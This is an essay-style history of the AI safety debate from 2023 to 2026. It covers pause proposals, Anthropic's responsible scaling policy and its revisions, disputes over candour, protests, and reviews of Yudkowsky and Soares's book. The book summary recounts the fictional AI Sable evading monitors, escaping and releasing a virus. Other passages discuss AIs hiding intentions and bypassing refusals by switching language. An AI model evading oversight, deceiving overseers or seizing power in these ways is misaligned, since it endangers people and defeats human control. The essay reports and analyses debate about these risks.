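Some effective altruists had told Elmore that radical campaigners would damage the reputation of everyone working on AI safety. She thought this unlikely now that so many different people were discussing AI risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* later reported a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The incident was relevant to the critics' concern about reputation, but one alleged threat can't show whether public campaigning helps or harms the cause overall.

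Scott Alexander summed up the debate in October and complained that most participants had posted a manifesto and then left the discussion. They broadly agreed on how a successful pause would work. Governments would ban training above a certain amount of computing power, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join. But they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

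According to Alexander, nobody in the debate would defend the letter's actual request, although many of them had signed it. He thought people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions it compromised between. Some wanted a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last no longer than the leading developers' advantage over their rivals. Others wanted a "regulatory" pause until a competent agency was in place, and still others wanted a total stop. Elmore objected that Alexander had borrowed these distinctions from opponents of a pause. She said the people on the streets mostly wanted a long pause, during which researchers might solve alignment or governments might write effective rules, and which would keep people alive if alignment proved impossible.

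Manheim concluded that many opponents of a pause had argued against something its supporters weren't proposing. Belrose also convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. That matches the posts fairly well, and most of the disagreement in them was over four predictions.

### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose worried that after a pause, companies would put all the chips and better methods they had saved up into one enormous training run, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities. This is known as the overhang argument. She noted that the computing power a dollar buys in GPUs had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

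An example with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the largest training run before a two-year pause has size 1. Without the pause, the largest run would grow fourfold every year. During the pause, the computing power available for a single run only doubles each year, because companies have less reason to invest.

| | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a two-year pause |
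|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 4 | 1 |
| After two years | 16 | 4, as soon as the pause ends |

The first training run after the pause is four times as large as the last one before it, and nobody has seen a model of any size in between. But it is only a quarter as large as the run developers would have reached by then without a pause. Without the pause, they would have reached a run of the post-pause size a year earlier, so two years of pausing delay them by one year.

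Whether that trade is good depends on whether the danger comes from the suddenness of the jump or the level of ability reached. Belrose thought it came almost entirely from the suddenness. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can notice what goes wrong, fix it, and use the older systems to help check the new one. After a big jump they have less time to do this, and the systems they understand may be too weak to help. Someone who thinks AI becomes deadly above a certain level of ability, however gradually it gets there, should prefer 4 over 16.

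Other figures are less favourable to a pause. If companies kept expanding their computing power fourfold every year while they waited, the first run afterwards would have size 16, and the pause would have gained no time. Better methods would also enlarge the jump. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision had halved about every nine months. At that rate, each unit of computing would become about six times as useful over two years. The run of size 4 would then perform like a run of about 25 with the old methods, and the run of size 16 expected without a pause would perform like one of about 100.

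Under the original assumptions, the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have led to a jump of only 1.4 times, compared with a doubling if nobody had paused. Overhang was therefore a weak objection to the pause the signatories requested, though that pause would also have gained them only about three months of delay.

Pause advocates had two answers. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Bensinger imagined that a dangerous AI was three years away. He argued that nobody could solve alignment in that time anyway, so it hardly mattered whether progress was smooth, and that any delay gave governments longer to step in. Manheim replied that, in a hypothetical choice, he would rather have three years of steady progress and a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI than a two-year pause, eighteen hectic months and a 10 per cent chance. Bensinger's answer works only for someone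 who thinks the chance of control under steady progress is close to zero, a view Manheim considered overconfident.

Elmore's answer doesn't depend on such pessimism. Regulators could raise the permitted size of training runs in small steps on a fixed schedule, so that AI progress would be gradual rather than a sudden jump. She took the idea from the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who called it a "moving bright line". Belrose doubted that politicians would manage it, and expected them to lift a pause in a hurry once other countries began to catch up. Her objection here is about whether governments are competent enough to prevent an overhang. Frontier developers have never paused together, so nobody has seen how large the jump would be.

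### Who would keep going

Belrose expected a pause in some Western countries to push AI work towards people who cared less about safety. Laboratories could work in secret and rent computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would join companies in other countries, perhaps working remotely, and governments outside the agreement would see a chance to overtake those inside it. Manheim, who wanted a moratorium, similarly argued that a company or country that stopped alone would do little to slow the race and would give an advantage to "the least responsible actors".

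Bensinger disputed that this advantage mattered. He didn't think the future would be any better if the most responsible developers built AGI first. He argued that they might avoid destroying the world themselves, but they still couldn't safely use their AI to stop others from building a dangerous one. A company that shut down would also avoid destroying the world, with less risk.

His reply is strong if careful and careless developers are almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe. With hypothetical risks of 95 per cent for careful developers and 98 per cent for careless ones, handing the lead to the careless ones adds very little danger. It adds a lot if the risks are 20 and 60 per cent. Bensinger and Belrose's apparent disagreement about competition was therefore still a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

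China came up repeatedly. Alexander illustrated the surgical pause by imagining that the West was about to create dangerous AI and China was two years behind, in which case the right pause would last 1.9999 years. A commenter called this "bonkers", arguing that no country wins by being the one whose AI destroys everybody, and that San Francisco had reckless developers too. Stein-Perlman wanted the leading laboratories to stay in the West, mainly because they might cooperate more easily. He worried that if the United States saw China catching up, it might end the pause early, and its companies would then use the overhang at the worst moment.

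But the letter's signatories had asked for all key actors to stop. Displacement is an objection to a pause that only some of them join, and Alexander pointed out that it doesn't rule out trying for a pause that all of them join. Countries could negotiate a treaty and refuse to sign until enough others had joined. That answers the objection for governments, provided that the momentum of the talks doesn't lead somebody to sign a bad treaty. It doesn't help a single company deciding what to do, which is why the argument came back in 2026, when people began urging companies to stop alone.

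### Whether safety research needs the next model

Belrose thought that alignment researchers learn mainly by trying things on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. As evidence, she cited the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They did theoretical work, argued on LessWrong and ran toy experiments, which she thought produced little of use and some misleading ideas that survived for years. She also cited MIRI's own admission of failure. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought companies could "already align pretty well".

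She was also optimistic because engineers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. In training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts those numbers in whatever direction most improves the system's performance. She argued that a secret plan to murder people doesn't help a system earn good ratings, so training would almost certainly weaken it.

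Commenters replied that researchers had no reliable way to tell a system that behaved well only in training from one that would behave well everywhere. Yudkowsky had put a version of this problem to Amodei and Steinhardt ten years earlier, using his example of a smile-making AI. It is also possible to read every number inside a system without understanding what the numbers do, and Belrose's argument holds only if gradient descent removes a bad motive even when no human can recognise it.

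The more direct reply was that researchers still had work to do on existing models. Manheim said that no ban would stop academic research on those models, and the letter's signatories had wanted developers to work harder on making them safe and understandable. Alexander would have preferred a proper survey, but the handful of alignment researchers he asked told him they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. If they were typical, a short pause probably wouldn't have hindered alignment research much, but that could change after five or ten years with the same models.

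People who accepted that stronger models help could still favour a later pause. The anonymous laboratory researcher proposed conditional pauses, an idea close to the responsible scaling policies that companies were starting to publish. Elmore thought waiting was reckless and wanted to stop with a margin of safety. She argued that nobody knew how close developers could safely get to superintelligence, that a pause would be fragile if the next step was fatal, and that campaigners needed an unknown number of years to win one.

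Researchers have since gained the stronger models that Belrose wanted them to have, but the disagreement continues. Working with those models had not reassured Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who still feared human extinction in 2026. That doesn't show Belrose was wrong about how much a pause would have held back research, because nobody can know what researchers would have discovered during one.

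### A pause that never ends

Barnett thought a temporary pause could easily become permanent. A 1958 moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground led to a treaty ban in 1963, and many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. One exception was the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists lifted fairly quickly.

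His best reason for expecting the same with AI was the difficulty of proving that it is safe. Many pause advocates fear that an AI could hide its intentions even from experts who examine it closely. Regulators might demand proof that a system isn't doing this, and Barnett doubted that a company could provide it within decades, let alone six months. Overhang would make restarting development even harder, because a longer pause would end in a larger and more frightening jump.

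Barnett also thought that maintaining a pause would require more and more force. From an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he reckoned that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost only around $1 million in 2023. If governments made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the effect within about a decade. He argued that countries can't even stop each other from becoming tax havens, and that the rewards for breaking an AI ban would be much greater. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

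Stein-Perlman replied that governments and their citizens would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state. Alexander agreed that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them. He was less sure that a long pause needed such extreme measures, since California had blocked most new housing without a police state. Barnett answered that one country training an advanced AI could defeat a worldwide ban, while a housing policy can survive a few new houses.

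The exchange weakens the prediction that a pause would lead to tyranny. If the world is too divided to enforce a pause for long, the pause is more likely to collapse, and the harms to worry about would be overhang and displacement. Belrose recognised this and said she had two separate objections, that a global pause probably wouldn't happen and that it would be harmful if it did. A critic can consistently believe both, but shouldn't add the full harm of a failed pause to the full harm of a permanent one.

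Elmore argued that a pause that continued because nobody had solved alignment would be working as intended. Barnett replied that such a pause would also deny people cures for diseases and enormous wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had once argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. Barnett objected that this treats people now alive as replaceable and assumes that humanity's values would survive such a wait unchanged. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI, civilisation had a better than even chance of being dead or in serious decline within a century. A commenter went through the articles he had linked in support and found that none came close to showing this. Alexander was still willing to consider a limited pause.

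Manheim proposed a middle option between a deadline and a permanent ban. The moratorium on each dangerous kind of system would have no end date, but experts could relax the rules for one kind at a time as they became convinced it was safe. This addresses Barnett's worry if safety is easier to establish for some systems than for others, but not if the system everyone wants is the general, superhuman one that nobody knows how to test.

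Barnett also forecast that people would demand stronger restrictions as AI improved, and so far they have. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement sets no time limit and has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Neither it nor Bernie Sanders's proposal a year later has led to a worldwide ban, so Barnett's larger forecast, that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade, remains untested.

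## Late 2023 and 2024: company safety thresholds, candour and protest

In September 2023, while people on the EA Forum debated whether anyone should pause, Anthropic promised to do so itself under certain conditions, in a document it called a responsible scaling policy (RSP) (Anthropic 2023). Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had been developing the idea. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR 2023), a week after Anthropic. METR presented such policies as a first step that worried companies could take themselves, but predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

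### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its newest model, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what people can find with a search engine.

A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as one with thousands of deaths, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. It also counted as level 3 if further training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training could give it either ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore wouldn't keep it at level 2, because someone who stole the model could cheaply undo that training.

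The policy then worked in four steps:

1. **Test.** Anthropic would test a model whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning.
2. **Compare.** It would set the tests to give a warning somewhat before the model became dangerous.
3. **Check the safeguards.** To train a level 3 model, Anthropic needed security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to beat and that a government could beat only at significant expense. To release one, it needed leading experts to spend dozens of hours on each topic trying to get catastrophic help from the model, and to fail.
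4. **Continue or stop.** If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. If the test had been too cautious, it could write a better one, update the policy and carry on. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock it away and its executives would consider deleting it.

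Anthropic wanted a sixfold safety buffer in its tests, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective computing power, the test should give a warning at 10. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at 9.9 units would face its next compulsory test after a fourfold increase, at 39.6, still well short of 60. But this works only if the testers know roughly at what point a model becomes dangerous. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure from the next version of its policy.

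Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had. Its board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission. The company expected most changes to be small. It could imagine loosening the limits substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but said it would consult governments first.

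Anthropic wrote the thresholds, would run the tests and judge the results, and could change the rules. Outsiders could read the policy but not enforce it.

### The exchange of October 2023

The policies divided people who largely agreed about the danger. On 14 October, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocates should support the policies. He worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He welcomed public pressure for a pause but thought pause advocates had no coherent proposal. He argued that anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the policies.

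He thought this would be easier to win than an immediate halt, because companies and governments are more willing to give up possible future gains than present ones. Once most companies had signed up, governments could make the rules compulsory for the rest. Eventually, a developer whose model might be able to seize power would have to show that it understood the model well enough to rule out hidden intentions. If it couldn't, it would not be able to proceed until researchers had solved that problem.

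Hubinger's plan relied on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried, and he thought developers could already run them reliably. Safety tests measure what it would try to do, and he said nobody yet knew how to make good ones. The AI researcher David Krueger replied that even capability tests could miss a lot, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models and connecting them to tools that make them more powerful. Hubinger conceded that his original statement was probably too strong, but he still thought companies could manage the problem, for instance by keeping their strongest models mostly in-house.

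Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy and had been helping to get companies to adopt these policies. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. His pause would also cover research into better methods and production of the most useful chips. It might last for decades, perhaps interrupted by small steps forward.

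He feared that campaigners would win something worse than this, such as a ban on large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, or a pause in only some countries. He guessed that an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without limits on chips, but that a badly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. He wasn't confident about either guess. He preferred to build agreement on conditional pauses, which even people who thought the danger was remote could accept.

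Christiano (2023) took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He estimated that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He accepted that this could still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it created a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A lasting worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

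Simeon Campos, who had worked on technical standards for AI, was much more critical. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) pointed out that other dangerous industries start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic had said that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to escape and survive by itself, but hadn't said whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did escape and survive, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or just unlucky.

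Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company abandon its limits in order to stop a worse company from winning. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version, but he thought every AI company could persuade itself that it wasn't the bad one.

Much of this disagreement was about who should decide when a model is too dangerous. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Hubinger that competition would push a company to avoid pausing and to end any pause as soon as possible. He wanted developers to prove to outsiders that the next step was safe before taking it. Hubinger and Christiano also wanted outside checks, and Christiano criticised letting Anthropic's board approve changes without independent oversight. Both still thought a company's own policy was a useful start, while Campos thought a weak policy with a reassuring name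 could do harm.

None of the four thought voluntary promises were enough. Karnofsky wanted the law to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves, and Christiano said he would have significant reservations about the companies' policies if he thought they made regulation harder. Campos expected them to do so, because he thought companies would lobby for the weaker version and politicians wouldn't be able to tell the difference. Hubinger replied that governments would have many more chances to improve the rules as AI became economically important, but Campos feared there wouldn't be enough time.

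### What became of the promise

Anthropic initially made a good deal of its promise to hold back. In a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called the promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally". Later versions changed it as follows:

| Version | Main change affecting the promise |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Signs that a model can act autonomously lead to more checks, not automatically to stronger safeguards. |
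| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level before it builds models at the current one. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. |

The central promise remained until the last of these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But by early 2026 the company was finding it harder to tell whether its models had reached a threshold. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

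Anthropic (2026) announced the complete rewrite two weeks later. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

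Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

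Campos had suggested something similar in 2023. He wanted companies to promise to follow strict rules if every other large developer did too, with reliable enforcement. Anthropic's version has no such enforcement, and the company decides whether the conditions apply. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals would create anyway. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers in some cases, but they can't stop a model.

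So far, the critics have been right about competition. Aguirre had warned that a company's own pause would face the same pressures as its decision to keep building, and Campos had warned that the white knight exception would undermine strong commitments. By 2026 Anthropic was using that exception, which it had once reserved for extreme emergencies, as its general reason for not promising to stop alone. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it made this change before competition had forced the choice.

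The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it could amend the policy, but it had also told readers to expect mostly small changes, and removing the main promise was not a small change.

The policies' defenders were closer to right about regulation. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That contradicts the prediction that voluntary policies would replace laws. However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but does not specify when they must stop, a requirement that Hubinger's plan needed governments to add. Anthropic also credits its policy with prompting safety work it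 might otherwise have delayed. It did build the level 3 protections, and it now promises to maintain or improve them.

### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

On 24 October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), two founders of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accusing fellow safety advocates of dishonesty. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly asked for less to seem reasonable. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

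Their main evidence was their conversations with investors, politicians and members of the safety community, most of whom they didn't name. They said that because others who privately shared their view were staying quiet, people kept telling them it was a minority view. They also complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme, and that ARC had described these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground". They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", and said that anyone who thought a saner world would stop could prove them wrong by writing that publicly.

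Christiano replied on LessWrong that he had never hidden his views, and linked to his post about regulation. Hubinger said he would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he opposed campaigning for a general pause. He compared it to climate scientists campaigning for an end to economic growth, which he thought had hurt their cause. Karnofsky's statement that he would pause the world came three days after the accusation.

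These replies are strong evidence against the claim that the best-known moderates were determined to conceal their views. They also suggest the complaint had some basis. Christiano said several people had asked him to write his post, and Karnofsky said a number of people had asked him to say whether he favoured a pause, so their positions can't have been very clear beforehand.

Other commenters disputed the word "lying". One on the EA Forum compared the moderates to someone who would prefer a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance, and argued that this is dishonest only if the person misrepresents their preference. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said Leahy and Alfour had probably misread what many moderates believed. He thought well-designed rules of this kind, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 per cent, and that pausing only training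 might not help much because companies would keep building up hardware.

Eli Tyre agreed with much of the accusation but described the behaviour more carefully. While assessing a grant, he had interviewed people working on AI policy. He thought many of them told officials about their sincere fear of AI-designed bioweapons but left out their fear that AI would take over. He suspected that some would lie if an official asked them directly about a takeover, but said he had no specific evidence.

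Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered a possible example from a Senate hearing. When a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had answered "I don't know". After checking the recording, one reader thought Matheny was answering a question about timing. Another thought he had avoided the question without actively misleading anyone.

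Tyre described tactical reticence. Many people with similar fears and reasons to protect their reputations will leave out the same things without discussing it. An agreement to deceive would require them to decide together what to conceal or what false story to tell. Leahy and Alfour cited no message or meeting in which anyone did this, and they complained that the safety community couldn't even coordinate on saying that AI progress should stop. Their post is therefore poor evidence for the secret campaign that outsiders alleged in 2026.

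The clearest example of concealment in the discussion came from opponents of the company policies. A campaign called Control AI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square, showing a video of Christiano giving a 50 per cent chance of doom and the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The campaign's aim was public from the start, but its website didn't at first say who ran it. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, asked Leahy and Alfour whether they were connected to it. The site now names Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

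### PauseAI and the cost of protest

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, publicly called for a halt. Its members held an early protest outside Microsoft's Brussels offices that May, and they also hand out leaflets and lobby politicians. According to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Holly Elmore, who came to lead the American branch, organised protests against Meta's decision to let anyone download its models, and protests in October before the British government's AI summit. In May 2024, about a year after the group was founded, supporters held small protests in thirteen countries before the next summit in Seoul.

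Elmore felt that effective altruists had let her down. She later wrote on their forum that they saw themselves as a technocratic elite and looked down on grassroots organising, and that funders had rejected her applications because they didn't like protests. She was angriest with people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and said she had met "snobby discouragement" since she started working on a pause. When she accused another user of looking for excuses to stay on a "corrupt" path, a forum staff member praised her work but asked her to step back from the thread. The relationship had become strained, though one campaigner's account can't establish how most effective altruists felt.

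Some who disagreed with her thought the movement would lose access to AI researchers if it protested. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, wanted safety groups to be where the best young researchers went to learn about the newest models. Governments could then hire people who understood both the technology and its dangers when the public eventually demanded regulation. He feared that pause campaigns would make AI safety more like the environmental movement, with a wider reach but less appeal to experts. A friend of his had already been told at a safety gathering that AI researchers were "worse than Hitler". One reply was that environmentalism had taken years to develop the faults he described, and that AI might arrive before the safety movement could develop them too.

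The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to Karnofsky, thought driving people away from the industry was a good idea. He argued that moral stigma could do almost everything regulation could, without the loopholes, if ordinary people came to see building AGI as reckless and treated its researchers and funders accordingly. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought the companies were already too powerful for this to work. Miller answered that they employed only a few thousand people. He and Ngo agreed that stigma could keep talented people out of AI. Whether that would help depends on whether, without them, the field would slow down or just become less careful.

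A second objection was about timing. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher influential among effective altruists, thought a pause would achieve much more later, when AI was closer to being dangerous, and that an early voluntary pause could use up the chance of a better one. Elmore answered that nobody can arrange for public support to arrive at the right moment, and that people would like the idea more as they heard more about it. Shulman's argument is stronger against pausing early than against campaigning early, because a campaign that has not yet won hasn't used up the chance of a pause. It might, however, annoy politicians whose help it will need.

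### MIRI turns to politics

MIRI, which had spent two decades trying to solve alignment, also decided to take its case to the public. In its January 2024 strategy update, it ranked policy first, communication second and research third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. MIRI would continue some alignment research, but it doubted that the work could succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. The team doing its long-running theoretical research left later that year.

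This was a large change for an institute whose founder had doubted in 2013 that governments could understand the problem at all. The public reaction to AI in 2023 had made an agreement seem a little less unlikely.

MIRI also rejected the tactical reticence that Leahy and Alfour had complained about. When it described its communications strategy in May 2024, it said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it would say so plainly even if this made it sound extreme. It concentrated on policymakers and on writing for a general audience, and left protests to groups such as PauseAI because it didn't think it would be good at organising them.

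## 2025: a book calling for a ban, and two camps are named

MIRI's decision to address the public led to a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then the institute's president, published on 16 September 2025. It calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Several reviewers from the two communities agreed that AI companies were taking an unacceptable risk, but they thought the book failed to show that disaster was certain or that only a ban could prevent it.

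### What the book argues

The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, reviewed the book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She counted three premises that the authors defend at length and two that they mostly take for granted. With the connecting steps added, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and one of them may succeed.
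2. Because engineers train these systems, they can't choose what a system ends up wanting. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception and join monasteries.
3. A superintelligence will have long-term goals of its own. Nobody will soon be able to build one that only answers questions.
4. Its goals will almost certainly leave no room for people. It doesn't have to hate anyone. It might use up the oxygen, overheat the planet with its factories, or kill humans so that they can't build a rival AI.
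5. If it wants something that requires our deaths, we won't be able to stop it.
6. Developers get one attempt, as Yudkowsky had already argued in 2022, and every existing plan for getting it right is hopeless.
7. There have already been plenty of warning signs, so it makes no sense to wait for more.

Piper thought the authors barely defended the third and seventh steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the leading countries should sign a treaty to halt AI progress. Anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 would have to accept international monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that lets people train powerful AI with fewer chips. As in Yudkowsky's *Time* article, the members would bomb a rogue data centre if nothing else worked, even under threat of nuclear war. They expect the ban to last for decades, and suggest using the time to make some humans more intelligent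 so that those people could work on alignment.

The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, leaves it to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using a new technique that makes it cleverer when it runs on more chips. Sable starts to think in concepts that Galvanic's monitoring tools don't recognise, and plans its escape. Later it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but gives people cancer. People give it enormous computing power to look for cures, which it uses to become a superintelligence. The authors say that nobody can predict how a real takeover would happen and that this is only an example.

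### Is there only one attempt?

Scott Alexander liked the book more than most moderates did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he recommended it to ordinary readers and said that its policy demands made sense if its assumptions were right. He called himself a "boring moderate" who put the chance of doom below 25 per cent, and guessed that MIRI's figure was between 95 and 99. He wrote that most people in AI safety wanted to keep companies honest, help the responsible ones stay competitive, and wait to decide what to do next until the danger was closer and easier to understand.

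Alexander rejected the assumption that a single AI would go from harmless to deadly too quickly for anyone to notice. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented Sable's new technique to make this happen. He had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from earlier that year in which AIs become dangerous more gradually and their developers get some chances to catch them. He said he had argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still didn't understand why they expected the change to be so sudden.

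He also wished they had said less about controlling GPUs and more about how to get major countries to agree. He was confident countries could run an arms control system if they wanted one. To get that agreement, the authors mostly ask leaders to say they would stop if others did, and ask everyone else to talk, protest and vote.

Clara Collier, who also calls herself a rationalist, was harsher in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the claim about having only one attempt depends on a sudden jump in AI's ability, and that the authors hardly try to justify expecting one. If AI improves continuously, she thought, researchers may get several chances to correct their mistakes. She also noted that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and that he now cited the fact that they don't write it by hand as evidence for that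 conclusion.

Yudkowsky told her that his argument didn't depend on a sudden jump. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same case in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He pointed out that Sable gets stuck at around human level for much of the story, and said that its sixteen-hour run was based on the behaviour of o3, a real OpenAI model. He compared gradual progress to giving an untrustworthy general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it is large enough for the general to stage a coup, and earlier tests don't reliably show what he will do from then on.

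*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response on LessWrong, similarly argues that the "it" in the book's title means a misaligned AI able to take over the world. People could learn something if a weaker AI tried and failed, but they still wouldn't have any experience with one strong enough to succeed.

Collier replied that this hides the difficult part in a definition. She doubted that an AI becomes able to take over the world at some level of intelligence. She said a takeover would require biological experiments, persuasion and prediction, and the biologists she had asked thought the experiments would take a lot of real-world time. An AI could be better than human experts at many things and still fail, and what happened next would depend on how people and other AIs responded. She withdrew some of her wording about an explosive takeoff. But she said the authors had promised to prove that everyone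 *will* die, and that she would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

One of the book's defenders answered that companies had repeatedly been surprised when their safeguards failed. For example, companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese. Collier accepted this as a reason to be very careful, but noted that many safeguards had worked.

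Bensinger's example of the general shows that slow progress doesn't remove the danger of the first AI that could win. It doesn't show how much researchers could learn before then, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about in 2022. Bensinger did have some evidence against the gradualists in that dispute. Christiano had said in 2022 that he might raise his chance of a sudden takeoff to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. That should make people less confident of a smooth transition, but it is far from proof that they will have only one attempt.

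### MacAskill and the "kitchen sink"

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, objected to the book's certainty and to its proposed ban. In a review on X, he argued that people could align or control each new AI with help from a slightly weaker one they had already aligned or controlled, rather than having to align a superintelligence by themselves. He also thought an imperfectly aligned AI might still be safe, for instance if it was too averse to risk to try seizing power. He considered a ban extremely unlikely and worried that a badly designed one would let slower developers catch up with the leaders.

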